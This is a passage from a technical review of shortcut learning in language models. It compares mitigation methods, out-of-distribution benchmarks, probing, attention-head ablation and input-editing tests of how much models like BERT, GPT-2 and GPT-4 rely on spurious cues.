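| Keyword similarity | 2.6 | 2.0, OOD −0.4 | 0.0, OOD −5.0 | 2.4, OOD +2.7 |
| Matching names | 2.5 | 1.6, OOD +1.0 | 0.0, OOD −3.6 | 2.4, OOD +2.3 |
| Shared words | 1.0 | 0.2, OOD +0.3 | 1.2, OOD −8.2 | 1.9, OOD +1.5 |
| Position relative to the subject | 1.0 | 0.0, OOD −1.5 | 2.7, OOD −5.8 | 0.2, OOD +2.2 |
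| Average | 4.7 | 2.9, OOD −0.45 | 2.3, OOD −5.31 | 4.6, OOD +2.33 |

Confidence regularization targeting word distance improved the model overall without making it less dependent on the shortcut. Average OOD F1 rose by 2.8 points, but the word-distance gap also widened by 1.1 points. The gap widened because accuracy rose more on the easier questions than on the harder ones, where it went from 70.7% to 71.6%.

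The method predicted the OOD result better than the change in the gap did. All six models treated with confidence regularization gained on average, and all six treated with learned-mixin lost, whether the targeted gap shrank or grew. Part of confidence regularization's gain on HANS came from its use of a teacher model, and its OOD gains may too, but Mikula and colleagues did not test this separately.

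Learned-mixin left the smallest average gap, mostly because the gap for answer length fell from 12.5 points to 0.9. Accuracy on questions with long answers rose only from 69.0% to 70.4%, so accuracy on questions with short answers must have fallen by about 10 points. People have a gap of 13.6 points for answer length, so there may have been no shortcut to remove. Without answer length, the average gap is 3.1 points for the untreated model, 2.1 after resampling, 2.6 after learned-mixin and 3.3 after confidence regularization. Resampling was also the only method that reduced the targeted gap every time.

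Most of the change in OOD scores came from NaturalQuestions. Confidence regularization raised F1 by an average of 5.9 points on NaturalQuestions and 1.3 on TriviaQA, and lowered it by 0.2 on AdversarialQA. Learned-mixin lowered it by 13.9 points on NaturalQuestions, 1.9 on TriviaQA and 0.2 on AdversarialQA. A paper that tested only on NaturalQuestions would therefore report a large gain from confidence regularization and a large loss from learned-mixin, while one that tested only on AdversarialQA would report almost no effect from either.

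These results are a weak guide to how well the methods work in general. The bias models often gave probabilities close to 1, which pushed the main model to avoid correct answers on the easy questions, so Mikula and colleagues had to scale the probabilities down. They tuned the settings on one shortcut, word distance, reused them for the other five, and trained each model only once. But the results show that OOD accuracy can rise without a fall in measured reliance, and can get worse while measured reliance falls.

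### What happened to the other shortcuts

Mikula and colleagues also measured each treated model's gaps for the shortcuts its treatment did not target. They report that these gaps grew on average by 0.31 points with confidence regularization, 0.38 with resampling and 0.6 with learned-mixin. Each figure describes only one treated model. For the confidence-regularization model, the paper's individual figures average 0.12, not the reported 0.31. Across all six models for each method, the average increase was about 0.0 points for confidence regularization, 0.3 for resampling and 0.6 for learned-mixin.

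The averages combine increases and decreases, but the word-distance gap increased much more consistently than the others. It grew in 13 of the 15 models treated for a different shortcut, and the average change across all 15 was an increase of 1.2 points. The largest increase, 3.8 points, came from using learned-mixin against matching names. Word distance was already BERT's clearest shortcut, so reliance could plausibly have shifted toward it.

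The evidence for displacement is limited. All 15 models were compared with the same untreated model. If that one training run happened to produce a small word-distance gap, most of the others would look worse by comparison. The split test also can't distinguish greater reliance on word distance from the loss of another shortcut that used to counteract it.

### How a shared shortcut hides progress

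Mikula and colleagues suggest that out-of-distribution accuracy can mislead because question-answering datasets share shortcuts. In an invented example, an untreated model answers 90% of questions correctly when a shortcut works and 60% when it fails. After treatment, the figures are 80% and 75%, so the model depends much less on the shortcut.

| Share of questions on which the shortcut works | Untreated model | Treated model |
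|---|---|---|
| 80% | 84% | 79% |
| 60% | 78% | 78% |
| 30% | 69% | 76.5% |

If the shortcut works on more than 60% of a new dataset's questions, the treated model scores lower on it than the untreated one. A treatment that made the model more dependent on the shortcut would look like an improvement on the same dataset.

To find out whether real datasets share shortcuts, Mikula and colleagues trained RoBERTa-large separately on four datasets and ran the split test on each resulting model with SQuAD questions. The table leaves out the two position shortcuts, which produced almost no gaps.

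| Training data | Word distance | Keyword similarity | Matching names | Shared words | Answer length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 4.8 | 2.4 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 10.9 |
| NaturalQuestions | 3.6 | 0.0 | 5.4 | 0.0 | 8.2 |
| TriviaQA | 5.2 | 4.8 | 3.9 | 4.5 | 43.2 |
| AdversarialQA | 1.7 | 1.9 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 12.4 |
| People | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 13.6 |

Every gap in the SQuAD model also appeared in a model trained on at least one of the other datasets. The model trained on NaturalQuestions had a clear word-distance gap, which suggests that the shortcut is useful on that dataset too. This could explain how confidence regularization raised accuracy on NaturalQuestions without reducing reliance on word distance.

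The evidence is indirect, because all these gaps come from SQuAD questions. It would be more direct to run the heuristics on the NaturalQuestions test set and count how many questions each shortcut solves. The TriviaQA model's gaps are also hard to interpret. Its accuracy on the harder groups averaged only about 50%, compared with 85% for the SQuAD model, so some of its gaps may be due to unfamiliarity with SQuAD's questions. For example, a model that had learned to give short answers would do badly on questions that need long ones, even if it used no other shortcut.

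### Questions written to defeat a model

The AdversarialQA model had smaller gaps than the SQuAD model for every shortcut where the SQuAD model's gap was above the human baseline, probably because of how the AdversarialQA data were collected. In *Beat the AI* (2020), people wrote questions while a model tried to answer them, aiming for questions that the model got wrong. Questions that the model could solve with a shortcut would not meet that aim. The project collected 36,000 questions in three settings, each with a stronger model than the last. This is similar to filtering out easy examples, except that people write hard ones to begin with.

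Training on these questions gave an average accuracy of 80.7% on the harder groups of SQuAD questions, compared with 85.4% for training on SQuAD itself. *Beat the AI* reports that models trained on adversarially collected questions do well on ordinary datasets, but less well when the model used during collection is stronger. Questions that defeat a strong model may be unlike ordinary ones. Mikula and colleagues cite other research suggesting that adversarial collection can introduce its own biases.

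A model can learn from questions that were collected against a different model. *Beat the AI* tested RoBERTa on questions that a SQuAD-trained RoBERTa could not answer. RoBERTa scored 39.9 F1 after training on questions collected against BiDAF, an older and much weaker model, and 41.0 after training on questions collected against RoBERTa itself. This fits the idea that different models trained on SQuAD have similar weaknesses, although F1 scores alone do not show which shortcuts were responsible.

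### Do OOD scores identify the least reliant model?

Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025), in *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?*, compared two ways of ranking ten question-answering models. Five were among the most downloaded on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, and the team trained the other five. One method ranked the models by accuracy on an OOD dataset. The other ranked them by their gaps on the split test, run on SQuAD for five shortcuts, as a percentage of each model's accuracy.

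They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which compares two rankings pair by pair. τ is 1 when the rankings put every pair of models in the same order, about 0 when they disagree on as many pairs as they agree on, and −1 when one ranking is the reverse of the other. Ten models make 45 pairs. The last column of the table gives the average drop in accuracy when shortcuts fail, for a RoBERTa-large model trained on the dataset in that row.

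| Dataset | Pairs ordered differently from the shortcut ranking | Kendall's τ | Drop after training on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 4 | 0.81 | 15.28% |
| AdversarialQA | 5 | 0.76 | 2.79% |
| NewsQA | 5 | 0.75 | 3.09% |
| SQuAD (in-distribution) | 6 | 0.70 | 3.17% |
| SearchQA | 16 | 0.25 | 16.21% |
| NaturalQuestions | 20 | 0.09 | 3.22% |

A table in the paper gives τ as 0.87 for TriviaQA and 0.78 for AdversarialQA, but its figure gives 0.81 and 0.76. Recalculating τ from the published rankings supports the figure's values.

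Accuracy on TriviaQA, AdversarialQA or NewsQA was a good guide to which models relied less on shortcuts. Accuracy on SQuAD, the in-distribution test, was almost as good, with only one or two more pairs of models in a different order. With ten models, that difference is too small to show that these OOD tests are better. SearchQA and NaturalQuestions were clearly worse guides than SQuAD. NaturalQuestions also produced most of the OOD gain from confidence regularization, so that gain is weak evidence about shortcut use.

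Answer length makes NaturalQuestions look somewhat worse than it should. Štefánik and colleagues count it as a shortcut without subtracting a human baseline, and models that did well on NaturalQuestions tended to have larger drops on long answers (τ = −0.47). Ranking the models by the other four shortcuts, without answer length, raises τ to about 0.18 for NaturalQuestions and lowers it to about 0.63 for TriviaQA, which shrinks the difference between the datasets but does not eliminate it.

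The same problem affects the paper's warning about choosing a model by its OOD score. T5-large scored highest on both NewsQA and NaturalQuestions, but its average drop was 4.65%, compared with 3.61% for ELECTRA-large, the least reliant model. T5-large's drop is about 29% larger, although the paper reports 23%. Most of the difference comes from answer length. On word distance, the clearest shortcut, T5-large had the smallest drop of all ten models.

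Štefánik and colleagues partly attribute the poor OOD tests to shared shortcuts, as in the earlier study. Sharing probably matters, but it doesn't explain which datasets worked best. A model trained on TriviaQA relied on shortcuts almost five times as much as one trained on SQuAD, and a model trained on NaturalQuestions relied on them about as much as the SQuAD model, yet TriviaQA was the best test and NaturalQuestions the worst. They also suggest that unusual formatting interferes. SearchQA passages contain markers between sections, and NaturalQuestions passages contain references, so accuracy on them may depend mostly on how well a model handles the format. They did not test this hypothesis by removing the formatting.

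The agreement in the table also comes from comparing quite different models. A larger or better-pretrained model may score higher on most datasets and have smaller gaps because it is better at the task. Evaluating a mitigation means comparing two versions of the same model, which removes most of that variation. In the 18 treated BERT models, the OOD score predicted much less reliably whether the targeted gap had shrunk.

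### When an OOD gain is evidence about a shortcut

An OOD gain shows that a treated model does better on a particular dataset, which may be all a user needs. It is evidence of less shortcut use only if the shortcut fails more often on that dataset than in training and nothing else about the treatment is likely to have raised the score. A fall in OOD accuracy doesn't prove that a mitigation failed, because the model may have stopped using a shortcut that still works on the new data. The same caution applies to the small gains on other NLI datasets.

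Many standard benchmarks may not meet the first condition. In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) examined leading OOD datasets from across machine learning. On most of them, models with higher in-distribution accuracy also had higher OOD accuracy, a pattern known as accuracy on the line. If the new data made shortcuts harmful, a model that raised its in-distribution score by using them should do worse on that data. They conclude that most of these datasets are unsuitable for testing reliance on shortcuts. In question answering, *Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models* (2022) found that in-distribution performance alone often determined OOD performance, and that training methods meant to improve robustness brought no significant gain.

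A dataset's average score can also hide useful evidence. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched standard OOD test sets and found groups of examples, sometimes containing more than half of the test set, where models with higher in-distribution accuracy had lower OOD accuracy, the reverse of the usual pattern. Splitting an OOD test set by a known shortcut, as Mikula and colleagues split SQuAD, would be a simpler way to look for such failures, but only for shortcuts that someone can write a heuristic for.

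Even then, the two sides of the threshold contain different questions. Those with distant answers may also have longer passages or rarer words, and the human baseline only reveals differences that make questions harder for people. Editing the shortcut within a single question avoids this problem because the rest of the question stays the same.

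## Measuring what remains: probes inside the model and edits to its input

When mitigation raises BERT's accuracy on HANS, information about word overlap usually becomes easier to find inside the model. Mendelson and Belinkov discovered this by examining BERT's representations, the lists of numbers it computes from a text before choosing a label. A split test could not have revealed this because it uses only the model's answers.

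### Finding a shortcut in a model's representations

A linear probe is a very simple classifier that takes a trained model's representations as its input, while the model itself stays fixed. To look for word overlap, Mendelson and Belinkov gave the probe BERT's representation $z$ of an MNLI pair and trained it to decide whether every word of the hypothesis also appeared in the premise. The probe computes

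$$P(\text{overlap}\mid z)=\sigma(w\cdot z+b)$$

and learns only the weights $w$ and the constant $b$. Half of the pairs had full overlap, so guessing would give 50%. Such a simple classifier can't work out much for itself, so high accuracy suggests that the representation already contains the information in an accessible form.

Accuracy alone doesn't show how easily the probe learned, since it might need a hundred examples or ten thousand to reach the same score. Mendelson and Belinkov therefore also measured description length, here the number of bits needed to send the overlap labels using a probe that learns from those already sent. Without a probe, each label costs one bit. With one, a label costs $-\log_2 p$ bits, where $p$ is the probability the probe gave it. Compression is the cost without the probe divided by the cost with it:

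$$C=\frac{L_{\text{uniform}}}{L_{\text{online}}}$$

A compression of 1 means the probe learned nothing. Encoding a thousand labels takes about 313 bits at a compression of 3.2 and about 208 bits at 4.8.

| BERT's training | Probe accuracy | Compression | HANS accuracy where lexical overlap misleads |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (random weights) | 59.7% | 1.4 | – |
| Pretraining only | 77.4% | 1.9 | – |
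| Ordinary training on MNLI | 88.8% | 3.2 | 38.9% |
| Product of experts, overlap features | 91.7% | 4.0 | 65.3% |
| Debiased focal loss, overlap features | 92.6% | 4.0 | 67.4% |
| Confidence regularization, bias model trained on little data | 92.3% | 4.6 | 53.2% |
| Product of experts, TinyBERT bias model | 90.9% | 3.6 | 63.5% |
| Debiased focal loss, TinyBERT bias model | 93.6% | 4.8 | 75.3% |

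Ordinary training on MNLI made overlap easier to detect, and every mitigation method made it easier still. The last row of the table has both the highest HANS accuracy and the highest compression. The size of the accuracy gain is uncertain because the untreated model's HANS score had a standard deviation of 18.8 points over five seeds. The compression figures varied much less.

Mendelson and Belinkov also varied the strength of a single method, debiased focal loss, and compression kept rising as they raised $\gamma$ from 1 to 4. To test whether mitigation makes all properties easier to extract, they probed for nine others, such as verb tense and sentence length. Average compression rose for all nine, but by at most 0.14 for eight of them. It rose more for sentence length, where the untreated models varied widely. The increase for overlap was therefore mostly specific to the shortcut.

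The evidence that more robust models encode shortcuts more clearly is weaker. Mendelson and Belinkov correlated gains in robustness with gains in compression across treated models, for seven combinations of dataset and shortcut. Six of the correlations were positive, from 0.29 to 0.76, but each covers only six to eight models, and none is statistically significant alone. The seventh, for negation words on MNLI, was negative, and compression rose there even in some models that did no better on the Hard examples. On SNLI, two methods improved HANS accuracy while lowering compression for overlap. One was debiased focal loss with a TinyBERT bias model, which also gave the highest accuracy in the table above.

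### Three explanations for the clearer signal

The first possible explanation is that the shortcut survives and mitigation changes only how the final layer uses it. Mendelson and Belinkov lean toward this view, concluding that current methods make predictions less biased but are "a bad proxy for learning unbiased text representations". If they are right, further training on other data could bring the shortcut back.

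It is also possible that the model has to detect overlap to handle it correctly. An untreated model can answer "entailment" to most high-overlap pairs without checking who did what to whom. Mitigation gives more weight to the pairs where that answer is wrong, so the model may learn to treat full overlap as a sign that it should check word order. Clearer information about overlap would then be part of the solution. Mendelson and Belinkov acknowledge that easier extraction "is not necessarily a bad trait".

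Overcorrection would produce the same pattern. Debiased focal loss with $\gamma = 2$ can train a model to treat overlap as evidence against entailment, and a larger $\gamma$ strengthens this tendency. Such a model would still depend on overlap, so a probe would easily detect overlap. Its accuracy would also rise on pairs where overlap misleads, the only HANS pairs for which Mendelson and Belinkov report scores. Accuracy on the other half of HANS would help rule out overcorrection.

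### Why encoded information may not be used

A probe shows that information is present, but the model may never use it. Hewitt and Liang showed in 2019 that a probe can beat chance at predicting meaningless labels. A 2020 study led by Ravichander found that models encode linguistic properties even when their task doesn't require them.

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, proposed removing the information and checking whether the model's behavior changes. Their method trains a linear probe for a property, then deletes from the representation the direction the probe relied on. For a single direction $w$, the new representation is

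$$h' = h - \frac{w\cdot h}{w\cdot w}\,w$$

Now $w\cdot h' = 0$ for every input, so the probe gives every input the same score. Another probe might still detect the property in a different direction, so the method repeats both steps until a new probe does no better than always choosing the most common label. The cleaned representation then goes through the rest of the model.

Deleting any large part of a representation can do damage, so Elazar and colleagues also deleted an equal number of random directions as a control. They tested BERT on predicting each word from its representation, with the word visible in the input.

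| Property | Probe accuracy (most common label) | Directions removed | Word accuracy before | Property removed | Random directions removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 92.3% (31.8%) | 264 | 94.1% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of name, such as person or place | 93.5% (86.1%) | 133 | 94.0% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% (59.3%) | 36 | 94.0% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% (58.5%) | 22 | 94.0% | 94.3% | 93.9% |
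| Grammatical relation | 76.0% (11.4%) | 738 | 94.1% | 7.1% | 12.3% |

The probe could easily find where phrases begin and end, but removing that information did not hurt word prediction. Across the six properties, probe accuracy was almost unrelated to how much word prediction depended on the property. The last row is less informative than it looks because BERT's representations have only 768 dimensions. Removing 738 directions leaves very little, and removing random directions did nearly as much damage.

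A property that is useless at one point in a model may still matter elsewhere. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may process phrase boundaries in earlier layers. When they hid the word being predicted, removing phrase boundaries lowered accuracy by about one percentage point, so the effect of removing them also depends on the task.

The original removal method can also delete more than the intended property. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) compares it with the two newer methods named in the title. In two of three cases, removing random directions hurt the main task more than the original method did, so the test gave no evidence that the model used the property. This did not happen with the newer methods. Models also recovered better after the newer methods when given the correct value of the removed property, which suggests that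 these methods deleted less unrelated information.

Mendelson and Belinkov did not use amnesic probing, but it could help separate the explanations for their result. If a treated model merely stores information about overlap, deleting that information should leave its answers unchanged. If the model uses overlap as a cue to check word order, the deletion should lower its accuracy on the misleading half of HANS. If the model is overcorrected, the deletion should make it answer "entailment" more often, which would lower accuracy on that half and raise it on the other.

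In UNMASK, Ravuru and Srivastava used LEACE, one of the newer methods, as a mitigation, erasing the directions for their verified shortcuts from BERT. Accuracy fell by about 15 points on MNLI and from 80.1% to 62.6% on SNLI, while HANS accuracy rose only from 52.4% to 57.3%. Sentences that entail each other often share words, so these directions probably also carried information that the task needs.

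### Switching off attention heads

Researchers can also disable individual parts of a model. Most such work on language models concerns attention heads, which copy information from one position in a text to another. Each layer has several.

Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, planted a shortcut in film reviews and traced it to a few attention heads in GPT-2. They inserted one actor's name only into positive training reviews and another's only into negative ones. Planting names in 72 of about 25,000 reviews (0.3%) lowered accuracy by an average of 33 points on test reviews that contained the actor associated with the opposite sentiment. With names in 1% of the training reviews, the model got every such test review wrong.

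To find the heads responsible, Eshuijs and colleagues used path patching:

1. Run the model on a review with the shortcut name and record the difference between its scores for the two labels.
2. Run it on the same review with a neutral name of the same length and gender, and save the output of every head.
3. Repeat the first run, but replace one head's output with the saved one.
4. See how much the difference between the label scores changes.

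Three attention heads in the last two layers mattered most, attending strongly to the shortcut name and pushing the model toward a label. The first layer's feed-forward network, which processes each position separately, also mattered because it supplied information about the name. To check this account, the researchers ran the model on reviews with neutral names and copied in activity from runs with the negative actor's name, but only along this route. This reproduced 57% of the actor's effect on positive reviews and 69% on negative ones, so some of the effect must travel by other routes.

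Disabling the heads removed most of the shortcut's effect:

| Test reviews | Original name, before → after | Misleading name, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 82.5% → 82.2% | 62.9% → 81.4% |
| Negative | 72.5% → 73.1% | 31.6% → 61.8% |

Disabling the heads reduced the average accuracy drop caused by a misleading name from 30 points to 6, with almost no change in accuracy on the original reviews. The negative actor's name now lowers accuracy on positive reviews by less than a point, but the positive actor's name still lowers accuracy on negative reviews by 11 points. Eshuijs and colleagues had traced the heads using the negative actor, which may explain why disabling them worked better for that name.

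They also used the finding to search for shortcuts nobody has listed. For each input word, they multiply the attention a head gives it by the amount of label information the head would copy from it, then add the results over the most influential heads. The method needs only one run of the model per review. On reviews without planted names, it picked out ratings such as "4/10", a known shortcut, but also legitimate evidence such as "good", so someone still has to decide which of the words are shortcuts.

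Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Process Negation*, studied a shortcut that models learned in pretraining. They gave six open models of roughly 7 billion parameters prompts such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a" and compared the models' scores for a right answer ("dog") and a wrong one ("frog"). The models chose correctly 92% to 97% of the time without the negation, but only 45% to 58% of the time with it. Adding "not" still moved the scores in the right direction in at least 95% of cases. The models responded to the negation, but about half the time too weakly to overcome associations like the one between "amphibian" and "frog".

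Zhou and colleagues then restricted attention from a chosen layer onward, so that heads at the end of the prompt could no longer bring in information from earlier words. Accuracy on negated prompts rose by 8 to 21 points in all six models. In Llama-3.1, it rose from 50.5% to 67.8%, while accuracy on the other prompts stayed close to normal. These gains are somewhat overstated because they chose the best layer for each model using the same prompts. Even then, the models got about a third of the negated prompts wrong.

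The effect of disabling attention depends on which layers are chosen. In Llama-3.1, disabling it around layer 17 of 32 improved accuracy on negated prompts, but disabling it around layer 14 sharply reduced accuracy, because those layers carry the information about "not". Eshuijs and colleagues also warn that later heads may compensate for disabled ones, which could restore the same shortcut. Neither study measured whether the model relied more on a different shortcut once the heads were disabled.

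### Editing the input

Editing the input tests whether a shortcut affects a model's predictions, and it requires no access to the model's internals. A researcher removes the shortcut from an example without changing the correct label, then compares the model's output before and after. Some researchers also use such edits to correct predictions, but this section covers only their use in measuring reliance on the shortcut.

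There are two common ways to summarize the results. The flip rate is the share of edits that change the predicted label. The average probability change measures how far the edits move the probability of the label that the shortcut indicates. If $x_i$ is an original example, $x_i'$ its edited version and $y_s$ that label, then

$$\text{flip rate}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\big[\hat y(x_i')\neq \hat y(x_i)\big]$$

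$$\overline{\Delta p}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(p(y_s\mid x_i')-p(y_s\mid x_i)\big)$$

The average change in probability and the flip rate can give very different impressions. Suppose removing overlap lowers the probability of entailment from 0.95 to 0.80 in every pair. The average change is −15 points, but the flip rate is zero. If the edit instead lowers the probability from 0.95 to 0.20 in a fifth of the pairs and does nothing in the rest, the average change is again −15 points, but the flip rate is 20%.

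Probability changes also depend on how confident a model is overall. With two labels, an edit that lowers the model's score from 2 to 1 lowers the probability from 88% to 73%, a fall of 15 points. If a mitigation halves all the model's scores, the same edit lowers the probability from 73% to 62%, a fall of 11 points. Measured reliance has shrunk by more than a quarter, although the shortcut matters as much as before relative to everything else. If a model starts out almost certain, halving its scores can instead make the measured change larger.

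### How UNMASK finds and tests shortcuts

Ravuru and Srivastava automated the whole process, from finding candidate shortcuts to reducing a model's reliance on them:

1. **Propose.** GPT-4o reads batches of MNLI examples without their labels and describes surface patterns, each with a line of code that detects it. This produced 625 candidates from 5,000 examples. Removing duplicates and faulty code left 172.
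2. **Filter.** A statistical test keeps patterns linked to a label in one part of the data, then repeats the test on the rest. After merging similar patterns, the pipeline kept the ten with the highest scores for strength, frequency and precision.
3. **Screen.** Among examples where a pattern points to the wrong label, the pipeline checks whether the model predicts that label unusually often. All ten patterns passed for both BERT and RoBERTa.
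4. **Edit.** GPT-4o rewrites examples to remove the pattern while preserving the correct label. The code checks that the pattern has gone, and another model, Qwen3-32B, judges the label without seeing the original one.
5. **Verify.** A pattern counts as used if removing it lowers the probability of its label by more than 3 points on average and the fall is statistically significant.
6. **Mitigate.** The same code divides the training data into groups for existing mitigation methods.

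The table shows six of the ten patterns. Of all ten, nine passed the final test for BERT and six passed for RoBERTa. The odds ratio measures how strongly a pattern is linked to its label in the data, and a ratio of 1 means there is no link.

| Pattern | Label | Odds ratio | Edited pairs | Average change in BERT | Verified in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two shared words | Entailment | 3.5 | 106 | −15.0 points | Both |
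| More than half of the words shared | Entailment | 3.2 | 188 | −13.2 points | Both |
| Hypothesis over 1.5 times as long as the premise | Neutral | 3.3 | 93 | −11.1 points | Both |
| Negation word in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 2.9 | 421 | −7.9 points | Both |
| Absolute words with opposite meanings | Contradiction | 8.1 | 47 | −10.1 points | BERT only |
| "Always", "all" or "every" in the premise, "never", "none" or "no" in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 10.0 | 27 | −7.4 points | Neither |

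The pattern most strongly linked to a label failed the test for both models. Ravuru and Srivastava take this as a sign that a model doesn't necessarily use a strong correlation in the data. The principle is right, but this result is weak evidence for it. Removing the pattern moved BERT's predictions almost as much as removing negation did, and the test had only 27 pairs. They estimate that the test had about a one in three chance of detecting an effect of that size.

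The other results depend on the quality of the edits. A reviewer checked 50 of the NLI edits and found five that no longer clearly had the original label, usually because the relationship had drifted toward neutral. All five were borderline, but if a tenth of the labels really had changed, even a perfect model would lower its probability for the original label by up to 10 points on average, which is similar to most of the effects in the table. Rewriting an entailment with different words can also make it harder to recognize, which would lower the probability even in a model that ignored overlap. Equally extensive rewrites that keep the pattern could serve as a control for the effect of rewriting alone, as random directions do in amnesic probing. Ravuru and Srivastava do not report such a control.

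Other flaws could hide a real effect. In one of their examples, the original hypothesis says Nepalese temples do not take the pagoda form "because no one knows this construction style". The edited version uses "cannot" and "unknown" instead. It passed the check for negation because the code's list of negation words includes "can't" but not "cannot". A model that relies on negation could still use it in the edited sentence, so comparing the two versions would understate that reliance.

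The method found no shortcuts in sentiment classification. In two datasets of film reviews, removing words such as "terrible" or "excellent" changed the probability of the associated label by less than a point on average. Ravuru and Srivastava say this is the right outcome because such words are part of the task. However, the test can't distinguish such words from shortcuts. The edited reviews had to keep their original sentiment, so they still contained other evidence for it, and the model didn't need the deleted words. Removing a shortcut would have just as little effect if another shortcut supported the same label.

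In comments labeled for toxicity, by contrast, removing words such as "idiot" and "stupid" lowered BERT's probability of "toxic" by 67 percentage points, the largest effect of any pattern. Those words are arguably part of what makes a comment toxic. An edit can show that a model uses a feature, but people have to decide whether the model should use it.

### What the edits showed after mitigation

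Ravuru and Srivastava used the edited examples only for measurement and repeated the test on four treated versions of BERT. Retraining on balanced groups reduced the average effect of removing a pattern by 60% to 62%, whether it changed only the last layer or the whole model. Product of experts reduced the effect by 51.7%, but it worked far better in some runs than in others, with a standard deviation of 22.8 points over three seeds.

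A larger reduction did not mean a larger gain on HANS:

| BERT's training | Reduction in the effect of edits | HANS | SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | – | 52.4% | 80.1% |
| Whole model retrained on balanced groups | 61.9% | 56.8% | 79.6% |
| Product of experts | 51.7% | 63.8% | 80.2% |
| Product of experts with extra weighting of rare groups | Not measured | 65.0% | 80.0% |

Retraining only the last layer brought no clear gain on HANS and lowered MNLI accuracy by 3.4 points. The mismatch may arise because a model that is less confident in the right answer has less probability to lose when someone edits the input. The ranking on HANS is also uncertain, because the two product-of-experts scores had standard deviations above 4 points.

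The best HANS score was 12.58 points above ordinary BERT's. On the half where the heuristics mislead, accuracy rose from about 5% to 37%, which is still worse than guessing, so the model still relied a good deal on overlap. The scores for the whole set and the misleading half imply that accuracy on the other half fell from about 99% to 93%, although Ravuru and Srivastava report that it stayed above 97% for every method except LEACE.

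Accuracy did not improve comparably on other datasets. SNLI accuracy barely changed. On the three rounds of *Adversarial NLI*, the product-of-experts model scored 22.9%, 28.4% and 29.9%, all below the 33% expected from guessing. Similarly, the best method for RoBERTa raised HANS accuracy from 74.5% to 78.6% but SNLI accuracy only from 84.3% to 84.4%. These results don't show that the failure moved elsewhere or that the models became broadly robust.

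The edits can't settle whether mitigation moves the failure elsewhere, because Ravuru and Srivastava measured the reductions only for the patterns that the mitigation targeted. They could test this with their existing tools by applying a mitigation method to the three overlap patterns alone, then using the same edits to measure BERT's reliance on the other six verified patterns before and after. If removing negation had a larger effect after mitigation, BERT would seem to rely on negation more. Editing the core feature as well would help rule out a general change in confidence.

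### Comparing the instruments

Any of these methods can help detect displacement, but only if researchers apply it to untargeted shortcuts before and after mitigation. The methods differ in what they measure and in how much researchers must know to use them.

| Instrument | What it detects | What it can miss | What someone must know or have |
|---|---|---|---|
| Challenge set | Errors when a particular shortcut misleads | Reliance on any other shortcut | How to write examples that reverse the shortcut |
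| Split test | A gap in accuracy between examples where the shortcut works and where it fails | Small gaps, and other differences between the two groups | A rule that measures the shortcut in each example |
| Linear probe | Information about the shortcut in the model's representations | Whether the model uses that information | The shortcut's value in each example, and access to the representations |
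| Amnesic probing | Whether later layers need the information | Use of the shortcut in earlier layers, and information a linear probe can't find | The same as for a linear probe, plus the ability to change the representations |
| Switching off heads | Which parts of the model carry the shortcut | Other parts that carry it too or take over when the heads are off | Matched inputs with and without the shortcut, and access to the model's internals |
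| Input edits, flip rate | Shortcuts that change the model's answer | Shortcuts that only change its confidence, or that other features back up | How to remove the shortcut without changing the correct label |
| Input edits, probability change | Smaller effects that leave the answer the same | The difference between lower reliance and a general change in confidence | The same as for the flip rate, plus access to the model's probabilities |

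## Large language models: scale, prompting and correction after training

Most of the models in the experiments so far are small by current standards, and researchers trained them on one labeled dataset at a time. A large language model usually receives its task in a prompt instead, so it may never learn the shortcuts of a particular training set. In the comparison by Liu, Zheng and colleagues, better pretraining also raised accuracy on every category of NLI challenge set, while no method aimed at a single shortcut did so. If that trend continued, targeted mitigation might become unnecessary. Current models make few mistakes on simple questions, but they are less dependable across versions of the same question, and training them to reason or use tools can teach them new shortcuts.

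### Shortcut tests in 2024

In *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?*, Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2024) introduced Shortcut Suite, which tests NLI with six shortcuts. Three are the HANS heuristics. For the other three, they altered 3,000 MNLI pairs by adding a negated statement such as "and green is not red" to the hypothesis, adding a phrase such as "red is red" five times, or rewriting the premise in the style of the Bible. These alterations should not affect the correct answer. The table gives accuracy with no worked examples in the prompt, and the HANS columns cover only pairs where the heuristic gives the wrong answer.

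| Model | MNLI | Lexical overlap | Subsequence | Constituent | Added negation | Biblical style |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 85.6% | 100.0% | 73.5% | 80.0% | 54.3% | 70.0% |
| Gemini-Pro | 76.2% | 97.7% | 48.6% | 47.2% | 53.1% | 62.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | 62.2% | 89.2% | 48.3% | 40.1% | 51.6% | 55.0% |
| Llama 3 70B | 74.5% | 96.8% | 39.9% | 11.1% | 59.7% | 64.0% |

GPT-4 got every misleading lexical overlap pair right, compared with 16% for BERT, but it still got a quarter of the subsequence pairs wrong. Adding a negation lowered its accuracy by 31 points and made it answer "contradiction" more often. Some of that drop may come from the test. One of the added statements, "and history never change", is not a logical truth, so a careful reader could answer "neutral".

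Yuan and colleagues conclude that larger models are more likely to use shortcuts, but their results are mixed. Llama 3 70B did worse than the 8B version on the subsequence and constituent pairs and better on everything else. In the Llama 2 series, accuracy on misleading constituent pairs was 25.4% for the 7B model, 0.8% for 13B and 34.9% for 70B. Accuracy fell steadily with size (33.1%, 12.1%, 1.6%) only when the prompt included three worked examples from MNLI.

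Worked examples in a prompt can encourage a shortcut. Three MNLI examples lowered GPT-3.5's accuracy on pairs with misleading lexical overlap from 83.8% to 38.7%. Examples from the shortcut datasets raised it to 90.3%.

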